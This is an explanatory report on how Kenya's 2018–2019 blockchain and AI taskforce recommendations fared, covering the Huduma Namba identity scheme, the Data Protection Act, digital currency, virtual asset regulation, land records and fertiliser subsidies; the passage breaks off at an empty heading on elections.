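# What became of the 2019 recommendations of Kenya's blockchain and AI taskforce

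## The taskforce and its recommendations, 2018–2019

The Distributed Ledgers Technology and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce, a panel of technologists, academics and business people, advised the government of Kenya in 2018 and 2019. Joe Mucheru, then cabinet secretary (minister) for information, communications and technology (ICT), appointed it in February 2018. Its report, *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya: Exploration and Analysis*, came out on 25 July 2019 with proposals on subjects ranging from land titles to vote counting. Most of them relied on distributed ledgers, which are records that many parties keep in matching copies so that nobody can easily alter a past entry unnoticed. Blockchain is the best-known kind. Artificial intelligence (AI) played a smaller part in the proposals. Kenya has since acquired a data protection law, a national AI strategy and a draft AI policy, but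 it is unclear how much the taskforce contributed to them.

### Appointment and timetable

Mucheru acted within a day of President Uhuru Kenyatta's call for such a body. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* listing, the legal instrument was Gazette Notice No. 2095 of 28 February 2018. The taskforce's scope went beyond the two technologies in its name. Baraka FM's *Bitange Ndemo to head digital technologies taskforce at ICT ministry* (2018) also mentions 5G wireless and the internet of things, meaning everyday objects with sensors and network connections.

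Bitange Ndemo, a University of Nairobi academic and former permanent secretary in the ICT ministry, chaired the taskforce. CIO Africa's *Who made the cut to new 11 person Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence* profiled most of the ten other members. Charity Wayua and Elizabeth Ondula worked at IBM Research Africa. Stephen Chege was director of corporate affairs at Safaricom, the company behind the mobile money service M-Pesa. Juliana Rotich had co-founded the crowdsourcing company Ushahidi, and John Walubengo was a computing dean at Multimedia University. Fred Michuki came from banking, Lesley Mbogo from the solar firm M-KOPA, and Michael Onyango from county government in Kisumu. The other two were John Gitau and Mahmoud Noor. By the handover the team had grown to fourteen, and Korir (2019), writing for the ministry, named Sachin Kamath, Daniel Obam and Martin Murungi among its members.

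Mucheru wanted a fifteen-year roadmap in five-year stages. The taskforce had three months to work out what government could do in the first stage. With further milestones in 2027 and 2032, that stage would end in 2022. In *Old Cracks, New Tech*, a policy brief for the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, Nyabola (2021) recalled considerable scepticism about the announcement, which came soon after the badly flawed digital election of 2017.

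### A finished report that nobody could read

The taskforce had a draft by mid-2018. Citizen Digital's *Blockchain taskforce mulls regulated digital currency* described an abridged version that proposed a central bank digital currency and a trusted identity for every citizen. TechMoran's *Kenya's Blockchain Taskforce recommending the creation of a local cryptocurrency* (17 July 2018) also mentioned a proposed registry of digital assets. Both outlets expected the final report by the end of July.

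It took another year. According to *Blockchain taskforce ready with report* (Kondo, 2018), Onyango told an audience at a university outside Nairobi in November 2018 that a 192-page report was ready and that the taskforce had asked for an appointment to hand it to Mucheru. Two months later, in *Relation between blockchain and real world* (Hussein, 2019), a post to the Kenya ICT Action Network mailing list, Hussein asked what was delaying the report. In April Hussein asked again in *Blockchain Taskforce Report* (Hussein, 2019), appealing to Ndemo by name. Another subscriber replied with a list of six policy documents stuck in government, including a 2016 ICT policy and the data protection bill, so the delay was not unusual.

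When Mucheru received the report, he said, "I have been sued for not releasing the report." Kenya News Agency's *Technology to help Tackle Corruption and Election Disputes* and Nation's *Blockchain technology can help Kenya win graft war* both quoted the remark, but neither reports that he explained the delay. The published text was 123 pages long, 69 fewer than Onyango had described. A change of layout could explain some of the difference, but Citizen TV's *Cryptocurrency plan will radically transform Kenya’s monetary system* called the July text a revised report, so the taskforce may have cut or rewritten parts of it.

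Officials could have known the taskforce's main ideas from mid-2018, since journalists did, so a measure from early 2019 might have drawn on the draft. The public and most of parliament had no full text until late July 2019. Anything the government had under way before February 2018 cannot have come from the taskforce.

### The recommendations

Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya’s Blockchain adoption* counts twelve headline recommendations. Nearly all of them touch on corruption, which the taskforce regarded as the main obstacle to Kenya's development. It saw tamper-resistant records as a way round the problem. Ndemo's favourite example was IFMIS, the government's financial management system: if the Auditor General could watch its transactions in real time, auditors could stop a theft before the money left. The other main theme was Kenyatta's Big Four Agenda of affordable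 housing, healthcare, food security and manufacturing.

On identity and public records, the taskforce wanted "a single source of truth" for all government documents and services, meaning one authoritative record that any office could use to check a claim. It would run on a state digital currency and on Huduma Namba, the single national identity number and register (formally NIIMS) for which Kenya began collecting data in 2019. Each citizen would also get a digital locker for official papers such as birth certificates and credit reports, according to South Africa Today's *Kenyan taskforce calls for state to regulate AI and blockchain*. Walubengo explained the reasoning in Nation's *Kenya blockchain report a welcome move*. A ministry's ICT director, and sometimes a junior technician, controls its records, whereas on a shared ledger several independently run systems would have to accept a change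 before it took effect.

The taskforce used India as its model for payments. It recommended that government and private firms jointly build a National Payment Gateway, which would lower transaction costs by connecting banks, cash machines and mobile money at one central point. It also recommended consumer education, stronger consumer protection, the use of the national identity to check customers opening accounts, and a law requiring financial institutions to report fraud.

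The digital currency proposal is less clear. In 2018 Ndemo had spoken of digital cash that people could use instead of notes, traceable from payer to payee. The draft from that summer specified legal tender with a fixed nominal value, open to everyone. In Walubengo's account, the final report was more modest, proposing that the central bank move its own record-keeping onto a blockchain and exchange digital tokens with retail banks. The trade site BitcoinKE understood the proposal as a sovereign currency that Kenyans could trade across borders. These projects carry different risks, and the central bank was wary of the whole area. In April 2018 it had warned banks against dealing in virtual currencies.

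The taskforce proposed a "digital asset framework" under which small firms could raise capital through initial coin offerings (ICOs), or sales of newly created digital tokens. It also urged the government to pilot ICOs with "an infrastructure coin" or one aimed at unemployment, as a way to borrow less abroad. *Kenya mulls over ICOs for citizens* (Ogundeji, 2019) includes reactions from two businesspeople in the field. Suyash Sumaroo of Horizon Africa liked the plan but wanted precise technical requirements. Peter Dole, whose company ran a blockchain land listing in Kenya, saw too much centralisation and called for disclosure of interests in whatever the taskforce recommended.

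For land titles, the taskforce recommended that the government first automate all land records, then amend the Land Registration Act and the Community Land Act and draw up guidelines for electronic titles. This order is sensible, because a ledger protects an entry only after it is made and does not show whether the original title was genuine. Mucheru saw a benefit for borrowers, since a landowner who had pledged a title to one bank could move to a cheaper lender without starting the process again.

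The taskforce was more cautious about elections than its minister, Mucheru. It advised the electoral commission to use blockchain first in electing members of county assemblies, to build confidence, and only later to tally a presidential vote. It cited Sierra Leone, where it said a blockchain tally had run alongside the normal count in 2018. At the handover, Mucheru was already looking forward to an electronic election in 2022 with a winner known by midnight. The trade site TokenPost also quoted him thanking the taskforce for recommending that the next election's results be transmitted entirely by blockchain.

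The proposals for farming, health and manufacturing are mostly about tracing goods:

- In farming, a blockchain "Agri-token" would carry fertiliser and other subsidies to farmers whom the national identity system had identified. AI and data analysis would help to detect fraud, trace unsafe food and deliver training, and citizens would have a service for checking where food came from.
- In health, patients would get tighter control over consent and rewards for sharing data with researchers, and a "health token" would reward healthy living. Customers could trace a medicine back through its supply chain.
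- In manufacturing, one electronic system would identify and follow inputs and outputs across the country, to expose counterfeits.

BitcoinKE's list also has housing allocation and cross-border trade, where ledgers would match buyers with sellers and cut shipping delays.

The taskforce gave conventional advice on cybercrime. Parliament had passed the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act in 2018, and the taskforce asked the government to bring it into operation, set up the national coordination committee and enforce it regularly. BitcoinKE also mentions a more ambitious proposal, to decentralise the system that translates website names into network addresses.

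The remaining proposals were meant to support the others. One was a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to deploy AI and blockchain to weed out corruption* (2019) reported that the taskforce saw this as a primary step, and Nyabola, citing page 79, noted that it would suspend existing laws that might otherwise prohibit some AI activities. The taskforce also asked for a larger domestic fibre-optic network, widespread public education about the technologies, and partnerships with private firms to pay for development. On page 98, it proposed a national "brains trust", a standing group of experts who would follow developments abroad and prepare the ministry for them.

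### How little concerned AI

None of the twelve headline recommendations, as BitcoinKE worded them, mentions AI. BitcoinKE covers cryptocurrency and may have favoured its own subject, but Nyabola reached a similar judgment from the full text. Nyabola found the taskforce less specific about AI and concluded that the government thought distributed ledgers far more useful for governing Kenya. Nearly all of Nyabola's page references for AI's uses and dangers fall between pages 39 and 46.

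The taskforce saw value in AI for analysing data, making decisions more efficiently, and predicting events. For the Big Four, this would mean shorter triage times and easier access to specialist doctors, forecasts of drought and pest attacks, early warning of machine failure in factories, and better tools for property searches and valuation. Two Kenyan start-ups served as evidence that the country was nearly ready. Twiga Foods used AI with blockchain to track produce and to assess the credit of small traders who could not otherwise borrow. M-Shule adapted school lessons to each pupil's progress. Because both were private ventures, Nyabola inferred that Kenyan business was ahead of the state.

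It also named four dangers. Automation could cause mass unemployment, particularly in the civil service. The state could use its new capacity to watch citizens and collect their data. Systems could encode bias or learn from bad data, a risk the taskforce thought high in Kenya because local data were scarce and developers trained many products on data from people living in quite different conditions. People could also use AI as a weapon, in cyberattacks or drones. The taskforce proposed more local research to address these dangers.

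The taskforce wanted light regulation. Nyabola summarised its position as a permissive environment that encourages innovation and uptake. South Africa Today reported in its headline that the taskforce had called for the state to regulate AI, and the taskforce did want rules that would balance the protection of citizens against private innovation. But neither Nyabola nor the press coverage mentions a proposal for an AI statute or an AI regulator.

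The taskforce's recommendations are weakest on privacy. Nyabola found it telling that the taskforce listed surveillance as a danger, named profit as a desirable result of AI and proposed the government as the main collector of data, but did not include privacy in its plans for deployment. This may be partly because Mucheru had a separate taskforce drawing up a policy and legal framework for data protection. A notice in the Kenya Gazette (2019) extended that taskforce's term by six months from September 2018.

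### Promises, and three tests

At the handover, Mucheru promised that Kenyans would read the report and give their views, and that it would then go to parliament for discussion. According to Korir's account on the ministry's website, he said the government would fully support the recommendations. He also promised to forward the report to the President, and the ministry publicly backed the group of expert advisers. Other outlets described a weaker commitment. The technology site Techweez quoted him as saying of the proposals, "We will definitely examine and support them", and ITWeb Africa wrote that the report would guide some of the government's policies.

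The taskforce's recommendations were not binding, and a government may have unrelated reasons for later doing what a taskforce advised. This report therefore distinguishes between acknowledgement, overlap and influence. Acknowledgement means that a later document names the taskforce or its report. Overlap means that a later measure does what the taskforce advised, whether or not the advice was its source. Influence requires evidence that the taskforce's report helped to bring the measure about, such as an official who credits it or a draft that reuses its wording. The timing must also make influence possible.

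The taskforce recommended Huduma Namba, and in 2021 Nyabola counted it as the only recommendation that officials had begun to carry out. But the government was already working on the idea before the report came out, so if either borrowed it from the other, it was probably the taskforce. While unveiling the taskforce, Mucheru told reporters that Kenya needed "a single source of truth" for identity and that the government was already working on one, according to Citizen Digital's *Govt sets up blockchain taskforce*. A year later, in February 2019, the government announced the collection of data, five months before the taskforce's report came out.

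## Identity, data protection and digital economy plans, 2019–2022

### Huduma Namba registration

The February 2019 announcement began a mass registration, for which the government wanted biometric data from everyone over the age of six living in Kenya. Nyabola recalls many threats that people who did not register would lose access to services. She also found official documents vague about how the state would use the data, apart from a promise to align it with the Big Four Agenda.

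The taskforce had wanted the register to support a larger system of blockchain records. At the East Africa Com conference in 2019, Ndemo said the register would be a starting point for blockchain-based government services, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya launches digital economy blueprint*. The larger system does not seem to have been built. An undated Nation article includes a call to revise the Huduma legislation so that a government blockchain would hold all Huduma Namba data, which suggests that none did when the article was written.

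The scheme therefore only partly matched the taskforce's recommendations, because Kenya began to build the single identity without the ledger. The evidence that the taskforce influenced the scheme is even weaker. The government was already working on the idea when it appointed the taskforce, and Nyabola describes the scheme as the culmination of decades of attempts to reform Kenya's identity system. The taskforce's draft, which existed from mid-2018, could have affected some detail of the design, but Nyabola does not say that it did.

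Nyabola writes that members of minority groups soon sued over the scheme because the old identity system discriminated against them and the new one did nothing to correct this. They also argued that the coercion was unconstitutional. The lead petitioner was the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a community that had long struggled to get identity cards. In April 2019 the High Court let registration continue for the time being, but only if it was voluntary.

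### The Digital Economy Blueprint

Kenyatta presented the Ministry of ICT's *Digital Economy Blueprint* at the Transform Africa Summit in Kigali in May 2019, about two months before the taskforce handed over its report. He offered it as a model to the other members of the Smart Africa Alliance, a group of 24 states that wanted a single digital market. The National Communications Secretariat, an advisory body under the ministry, led the drafting. The blueprint has five pillars: digital government, digital business, infrastructure, innovation-driven entrepreneurship, and digital skills and values.

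The ministry named AI and blockchain in its opening chapter, among disruptive technologies with great potential for economic development, and again in its chapter on entrepreneurship. It gave them separate entries only late in the document, in a list of emerging trends that starts with gaming and the internet of things. In the AI entry, it only defined the term and noted that machine intelligence has guided decisions in health, farming and retail. It also included AI among the advanced skills it wanted ICT graduates to have. It wrote more about distributed ledgers, and more cautiously. It mentioned cryptocurrencies, smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) and other record-keeping, then warned that criminals have exploited the technology because it can conceal people's identities. The ministry advised countries to look for ways to use ledgers while building skills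 and a legal framework to protect users. For Kenya, it added, "it would be important to consider the work and recommendations" of the taskforce.

The Blueprint's clear acknowledgement of the taskforce's recommendations is odd because the public could not yet read them. The drafters evidently knew that some recommendations existed, and they had the opportunity to use them. Onyango had said in November 2018 that the report was finished, and Mucheru, the minister waiting to receive it, signed the Blueprint's preamble.

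The text gives little sign that its drafters used the taskforce's advice. They told Kenya to consider that advice, which they would be unlikely to do if they had already built it into their plan. Their acknowledgements thank several ministries, the central bank, the revenue authority and companies including Huawei and Safaricom, but not the taskforce. The taskforce's most distinctive idea, using a ledger, is also missing where one would expect it, in the ministry's proposals to reduce land fraud by digitising the records and to reduce corruption by putting government processes online.

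Both documents also make more general recommendations in common, favouring a national digital identity, interoperable payment systems, stronger consumer protection, more fibre-optic cable and regulatory sandboxes. None of these ideas was unique to the taskforce, and the two groups could easily have drawn them from the same foreign models. The ministry cited Estonia, Singapore, India's Aadhaar identity numbers and the World Bank's digital pillars. The ministry also proposed a Digital Economy Implementation Secretariat with members from government, business and research. This looks a little like the taskforce's "brains trust", but the secretariat was meant to coordinate delivery of the plan, whereas the brains trust would have monitored developments abroad.

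The ministry went further than the taskforce on privacy. It described data protection as one of the things that make a digital economy possible, called for a law backed by an institution, and recommended the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a model for the region. It noted that a privacy bill was already under discussion. But it also wrote in the same document that avoiding the collection and storage of data "can no longer be our guiding principle".

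### The Data Protection Act 2019

Article 31 of Kenya's 2010 constitution guarantees privacy, but a first data protection bill from 2012 or 2013 had lapsed, as Techweez recalled in *Review Kenya Data Protection Bill* (2018). By late 2018 there were two rival bills, one from the Senate's ICT committee under Gideon Moi and the other from a taskforce set up by Mucheru. He had set it up on 11 May 2018, ten weeks after Ndemo's, according to the *Request for Comments on the Proposed Privacy and Data Protection Policy* (2018) from Kenya's Ministry of ICT. Nation's *Data protection Act* says that this second taskforce had twelve members and was meant to restart a process that had repeatedly stalled. The London campaign group Privacy International and its Kenyan partners welcomed the effort but found significant shortcomings in the draft.

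Mucheru approved the ministry's bill in May 2019, according to Techweez's *Data Protection and Privacy Bill 2018 Given a Go Ahead* (2019). Aden Duale, the majority leader, then sponsored a Data Protection Bill in the National Assembly. It had its first reading on 4 July, three weeks before the taskforce's report was released, so its sponsors cannot have worked from the published text. Members of parliament could have used the report when they later considered changes, but the list of submissions annexed to the National Assembly's *Report on the Consideration of the Data Protection Bill, 2019* (2019) shows no sign of this. The committee held fifteen meetings with interested parties and received sixteen memoranda. The list includes Amnesty International, Google, Mozilla, digital lenders and the "Taskforce that formulated the Bill", meaning the data protection group, but not Ndemo's taskforce.

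One person, John Walubengo, sat on both taskforces, so ideas could have passed between them without being written down. But he gave a different reason for the bill at a public forum on 1 August 2019, a week after the handover. According to KICTANet's *Report of the 12th Kenya Internet Governance Forum* (2019), he said that the GDPR led European firms to prefer partners in countries with strong data protection laws, and that Kenya was losing business to Ghana, South Africa and Mauritius, which had such laws.

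Kenya wanted a data protection law on the European pattern because of trade, and Huduma Namba helps to explain why parliament passed one in 2019 after so many years. Specialists had connected data protection with the identity system early. *Data Protection Notes from Discussion 2018* (2019), from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, covers biometrics, the new identity system and data breaches at Aadhaar. Kenya's Ministry of Sports, Culture and Heritage said in a notice, *Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act*, that concerns about the registration exercise had speeded up the law. Nyabola goes further, writing that the litigation forced the government to pass it hastily. Kenyatta signed the Act on 8 November, and it took effect on 25 November, as a post quoted in Global Voices' *Kenya now has a data protection law* (2019) announced.

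Section 35, on automated decisions, is the Act's most important provision for AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or significantly affects them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. An organisation that takes such a decision must notify the person, who can ask it to reconsider or to decide again by some other means. The rule would cover a loan app that rejected an applicant by algorithm alone. EY (2026) lists the Act's safeguards as human intervention, a chance to express one's views and a right to contest the decision.

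Those three safeguards also appear together in Article 22 of the GDPR. *Kenya's Data Protection Regime*, a journal article on the Act, describes the whole law as largely modelled on the GDPR. It is therefore fairly clear that Kenya's first legal rule on automated decisions came from the GDPR rather than the taskforce.

The Act arguably did not carry out the taskforce's advice. The taskforce did list privacy violations and biased systems among the dangers of AI, and the Act offers some protection against both. But the taskforce responded to those dangers by recommending more local research, and, as Nyabola complained, it left privacy out of its plans for deploying AI. She points out that the report predates the Act, but this only partly excuses the omission, since privacy bills were circulating throughout 2018 and a taskforce member was helping to write one. The Act comes closest to the taskforce's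 advice in health, where the taskforce wanted patients to have tighter control over consent.

The Act makes the taskforce's programme harder to carry out in one respect. It lets people demand the correction or deletion of false or misleading data about them, but blockchains are attractive because past entries are hard to alter. Engineers can avoid this conflict by keeping personal details in an ordinary database and putting only a coded reference on the ledger, but then the ledger no longer holds the record itself. In 2021 Nyabola called for an urgent framework on how the Act should apply to AI and blockchain.

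The Act has since become the basis for Kenyan rules on AI. The draft AI policy of 2026 would require organisations that develop or deploy AI to comply with it, according to The Star's *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans data* (2026). Enforcement has been slower. Kenya appointed its first data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, only in late 2020, and in January 2021 Mucheru named another taskforce to write the Act's general regulations, according to Techweez's *CS Mucheru Names Taskforce to Develop The Data Protection General Regulations* (2021). Five years after the Act was passed, KICTANet's *Kenya's Data Protection Journey* found growing compliance among businesses, but also limited resources, uneven enforcement and low awareness among small firms.

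### The rulings and Maisha Namba

The High Court decided the Nubian Rights Forum case on 30 January 2020, almost three months after Kenyatta had signed the Act, so any pressure the litigation put on parliament came while the case was pending. The judges let the government go ahead with the register if it first enacted a comprehensive regulatory framework. They ruled out collecting DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. The new Act alone did not satisfy them, because the institutions and regulations needed to apply it did not yet exist.

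The government began to roll out Huduma cards in November 2020, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law organisation, challenged the roll-out in court. Concern over Huduma Namba had hastened the passage of the Data Protection Act. According to Lawyers Hub, a legal policy group in Nairobi, the court had to decide whether the Act applied to earlier actions that affected privacy, and whether it covered the collection of data for Huduma Namba. In October 2021 the High Court ruled that it did both, and quashed the roll-out because the government had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, a study of risks that the Act requires before any processing likely to endanger people's rights.

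Kenyatta left office in 2022. His successor, William Ruto, replaced Huduma Namba in 2023 with Maisha Namba, a number that a person receives at birth and keeps for life, and a new identity card. The new scheme was also challenged in court. It keeps the taskforce's aim of one identity for each citizen. Like Huduma Namba, which the taskforce had endorsed, it relies on a central population register that the state controls. Walubengo saw control by a single keeper as a weakness and had wanted a shared ledger to fix it.

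### The cybercrime law

A separate court case limited the government's freedom to follow the taskforce's advice to bring the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act 2018 into operation. In May 2018, just before the law took effect, the High Court had suspended 26 of its sections at the request of the Bloggers Association of Kenya, which feared for freedom of expression.

The suspension was still in force when the taskforce reported. At the August 2019 forum, Raymond Bett, who led the Kenyan branch of ISACA, an association of information-security professionals, said that the law already covered the protection of critical infrastructure and would take effect once the case ended. Joseph Nzano of the Communications Authority complained that court cases were diluting such laws. Others had doubts about the law itself, including Aprielle Moraa, a company head and ISACA board member, who thought its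 penalties were out of proportion to the offences.

The High Court dismissed the bloggers' petition in February 2020, and the suspended sections came into force. The government also formed the national coordination committee that the taskforce had asked for, and in 2022 the committee issued a national cybersecurity strategy. This is very weak evidence of the taskforce's influence, because the Act already required the committee and the timing depended on the judges.

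### Nyabola's count and the Digital Master Plan

In May 2021, before the second Huduma Namba ruling, Nyabola concluded that work had begun on only one of the taskforce's recommendations, the identity database. She worked from the text of the 2019 report, press coverage and public information about a few AI projects. She acknowledged that much of the information on those projects was proprietary or unpublished, and she found no significant public action on AI whose results she could measure.

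Her finding is valuable because she had read the full report and was writing less than two years after its release. It is still a rough count, because she did not go through the recommendations one by one and would have missed work inside ministries. She listed the cybercrime law among the taskforce's practical recommendations but did not count it as begun, although its suspended sections had come into force more than a year earlier. At least two measures were under way by the test of overlap. Her wording also does not establish whether the recommendations caused the government to act, since a government can begin to "implement" a recommendation by continuing what it was already doing. Five months later the court quashed the card roll-out, and the one item on her list stalled as well.

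The next broad plan was the ICT ministry's Kenya National Digital Master Plan 2022–2032. CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* lists the plan's pillars as digital infrastructure, digital government services, digital skills, and digital innovation and entrepreneurship. These are close to the Blueprint's five pillars, without digital business, so the plan's structure probably owes more to the Blueprint than to the taskforce. The plan also overlaps with the taskforce's recommendations for more fibre-optic cable and widespread public education, but any digital plan of the period would have covered both.

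The treatment of AI had changed more. CIPIT reports that the Master Plan identifies AI as a significant emerging technology and gives the government two roles, as regulator and as promoter of research and development. The regulatory role is a departure from the taskforce, which had wanted a permissive environment for AI. CIPIT's summary does not mention blockchain, though it was written to introduce an AI strategy and would naturally focus on AI. CIPIT names both the taskforce's report and the Master Plan as sources for the AI Strategy, on which work began in April 2024, but does not suggest that the report shaped the plan.

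## The proposals on money, land, elections and sandboxes, 2019–2026

The taskforce's proposals on payments, land titles and votes were specific enough that their outcomes are fairly easy to check. *Collaborative regulation for digital transformation in Kenya* (Hernandez, 2023), a review for the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists ten parts of the taskforce's implementation plan. The digital currency, the digital asset framework and the sandbox for financial firms are each a separate part.

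Most of these proposals needed action from bodies that Mucheru did not control. The central bank and the electoral commission are independent under the constitution, and the Treasury and the lands ministry had their own ministers. His promise of full support therefore mattered less for these proposals than for the ICT ministry's plans.

### A digital shilling

The taskforce recommended a state digital currency, though accounts differ on whether the public or only banks would hold it. One member told Techweez in July 2019 that the currency should "recognize the flow of money, identity of people", so it was partly meant to trace payments.

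In February 2022 the Central Bank of Kenya (2022) issued a discussion paper on a central bank digital currency and gave the public until 20 May to comment. The bank was already sceptical, concluding that the benefits of a Kenyan digital currency "remain unclear" and that issuing one could pose considerable risks (quoted by a subscriber in KICTANet's *Can Digital Currency Help Kenya?*).

The consultation did not change the central bank's position. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *Kenya CBDC Tracker*, the bank published the results in 2023 and noted that most respondents had thought a central bank digital currency was the same as crypto assets. In June 2023 it announced that a digital currency "may not be a compelling priority in the short to medium term" and that the allure of such currencies was fading worldwide, but said it would keep monitoring developments elsewhere. The undated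 tracker lists Kenya as still in the research phase.

The bank therefore studied the taskforce's idea and declined it for the time being. Its decision to study the idea is weak evidence that the taskforce influenced it, because central banks in many countries were looking at digital currencies by 2022, and the discussion paper noted how much attention these currencies were getting.

### The payment gateway

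Kenya already had parts of the network that the taskforce's National Payment Gateway was meant to connect. In 2017 the banks had launched Pesalink, for instant transfers between accounts, and in 2018 the mobile operators had begun linking their customers' wallets.

The closest written match is the second draft of the Digital Economy Strategy, from October 2020. According to Hernandez's summary, the draft included a national payment gateway among the government services to integrate, along with digital identity and a national addressing system. Its drafters could have taken the idea from the taskforce, but they were also expanding on the Digital Economy Blueprint, which had called for interoperable payments before the taskforce reported.

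The government later built a narrower system. In 2023 it told its agencies to collect their fees through the eCitizen portal and one mobile-money number. This centralised payments to the state but did not help shopkeepers whose customers use a different network. Meanwhile, private payment firms have continued to connect to one another gradually. Airtel Money customers could not transfer money directly to bank accounts through Pesalink until November 2026.

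The central bank has since proposed a new payments law, the National Payment System Bill. According to Techweez's *New Payment Bill Wants to Force Banks and M-PESA to Open Up* (2026), the bill would strengthen consumer protection, which the taskforce had also wanted, and set rules on open finance. Open finance generally lets customers have their financial data passed to a competing provider. It could make payments cheaper by letting new firms in, but sharing data is different from sending all payments through a common gateway. The bill had not become law as of September 2026.

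### Coin offerings and the law on virtual assets

The taskforce made two proposals about initial coin offerings. It wanted a legal framework that would let citizens and small firms raise money by selling tokens, and it wanted the government to sell its own coins. Business Daily confused the two proposals in 2019, when it presented fundraising by citizens as a way to control the government's debt.

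Kenya has now done the first, more than six years later. Its regulators were hostile at first. The Capital Markets Authority, which supervises share and bond markets, had warned against coin offerings just before the government set up the taskforce, according to ITWeb Africa's *Lack of legislation won't curb Kenya's blockchain enthusiasm*. When Wiseman Talent Ventures took the authority to court in a 2019 case, the High Court treated the company's coin offering as a security, so existing investor protection rules applied.

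The reasons for the change of policy are unusually well documented. In its *Draft National Policy on Virtual Assets and Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2024), Kenya's National Treasury listed fifteen regulatory developments, starting with a central bank warning about bitcoin in December 2015. The decisive ones came late:

- In September 2022 the regional body against money laundering adopted an evaluation that called on Kenya to decide whether to ban virtual assets or allow them. If it allowed them, it would have to license or register the firms and supervise them.
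- In July 2023 Worldcoin alarmed Kenyans by offering them tokens in exchange for biometric data. A National Assembly committee then recommended a comprehensive system of oversight.
- In September 2023 officials finished an assessment of how criminals could exploit virtual assets, and the government decided to regulate.

The Treasury's chronology includes private members' bills and a draft law led by the Blockchain Association of Kenya, but not the taskforce. In its acknowledgements, the Treasury credits the 2023 risk assessment as the basis for the policy. The omission does not prove that the 2019 report had been forgotten, and the ICT ministry was represented on the working group. But the Treasury's explanation is complete without the taskforce, and pressure over money laundering fits the dates much better than the taskforce's report does.

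Parliament passed the Virtual Asset Service Providers Act in 2025, and it took effect on 4 November that year. The text published by Kenya Law defines a virtual asset as a digital representation of value that people can trade or transfer and can use for payment or investment. Only a company limited by shares may get a licence to deal in such assets as a business. A licensed company must keep an office in Kenya, hold customers' assets separately from its own, have its accounts audited and meet capital requirements. It may not run services that hide where tokens came from.

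Under the Act, a company needs a regulator's approval before it can raise money by selling a new token, and an individual may not issue or promote an offering at all. This is narrower than the taskforce's proposal, which referred to citizens raising funds, although a small trader could get around the ban on individuals by forming a company.

The detailed rules took longer. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Draft Virtual Asset Service Providers Regulations 2026* (2026) covered the white paper (a prospectus for buyers) that an issuer must publish, the period for advertising a coin, and tokens that represent real-world property. *Crypto Firms in Kenya Now Need a CBK and CMA License* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the final regulations appeared in July and that the transition period for existing firms ended on 4 November 2026. On 13 November, the central bank and the Capital Markets Authority announced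 that the regulations were in operation. A company that trades without a licence risks a fine of up to 25 million shillings.

The licensing system was barely working at the end of November. In *Kenya's Crypto License Deadline Passed With No Register Yet*, Stone (2026) reports finding no list of licensed firms on either regulator's website on 30 November. Commentators also disagree about who approves a coin offering. Stone reads the Act as giving the job to the Capital Markets Authority, while Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, names the central bank.

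None of this carries out the taskforce's second proposal, that the state issue "an infrastructure coin" or one aimed at unemployment. When a regulator approves a company's offering, the company gets the money and the buyers bear the risk that it fails. The state's job is to check what the company tells buyers and to punish fraud. If the government sold a coin, it would get the money and owe the buyers something in return, perhaps repayment with interest, a share of road tolls or the use of a service.

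The taskforce's main argument was that coins would reduce foreign debt. They might, but a coin that promises repayment is still public debt, and one that promises toll income commits future government revenue. Kenya also already had a simpler way to raise infrastructure money from ordinary citizens through M-Akiba, a programme that began selling them small government bonds by mobile phone in 2017.

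The Act's rules on licences and offerings do not create a government coin, and the Treasury's chronology records no attempt to issue one. The unemployment coin may have been connected to Ajira, a state programme for online work. Hernandez reports that under the plan, users would exchange work for blockchain tokens.

A private digital shilling may now arrive before a public one. The Act covers stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency or other asset, but not digital money that the central bank issues. In November 2026 Supercoin's managing director, Gideon Greaves, said the company had applied for a licence in Kenya and was preparing a shilling-backed coin, according to Capital FM's *Supercoin Pushes to Introduce Kenyan Shilling-Backed Stablecoin* (2026). Such a coin would be a company's promise to pay shillings, so its holders would depend on that company's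 reserves.

### Land records

The taskforce proposed that Kenya automate its land records, change the law to allow electronic titles and use blockchain to make land transactions more transparent. Hernandez notes that the taskforce counted digitising the registry among its "quick wins".

Kenya has made progress on the first two steps. A business reform law of March 2020 amended the Land Registration Act to let parties sign land documents electronically. In April 2021 Kenyatta launched Ardhisasa, an online platform where people can search the register and apply for transfers and other transactions. It started with Nairobi and has since spread to other counties, but converting old paper files has been slow.

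Digitising a registry means copying its records into a database, which an official with the right access can still alter. An electronic title changes the law by giving a digital record the legal force of a paper certificate. A blockchain registry would go further and take the record out of any single office's control. Ardhisasa, a government system under the lands ministry and the National Land Commission, carries out the groundwork the taskforce proposed, but there is no good evidence that it stores titles on a shared ledger.

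The groundwork also did not depend on Ndemo's taskforce. Hernandez shows from the Kenya Gazette that by August 2018 the government had a different taskforce working on electronic land transactions, registration and conveyancing. Because that taskforce reported only on land, it is a more likely source for the changes of 2020 and 2021. Private firms such as Peter Dole's experimented with ledgers, but an entry in a private ledger cannot transfer legal ownership.

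### Fertiliser subsidies

Kenya has adopted the farmer identification proposed in the taskforce's "Agri-token" plan, but not the blockchain token. In 2023 the government registered farmers across the country and began sending them electronic vouchers by text message. Each voucher lets a farmer buy a set amount of fertiliser at the subsidised price from a depot.

This meets part of the taskforce's aim by making it harder for middlemen to collect subsidies in the names of farmers who do not exist. A blockchain would have added a shared record of who received what, which outsiders could have checked. It would not have prevented the programme's worst failure, the sale of fake fertiliser to farmers through official depots, which came to light in 2024. Even a secure record of vouchers does not show whether the fertiliser is real. The taskforce's separate proposals for tracing farm and factory goods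 were more relevant to that problem.

Interest in blockchain has continued outside the subsidy scheme. *Blockchain in Agriculture* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, covers its use in Kenyan farm supply chains.

### Elections

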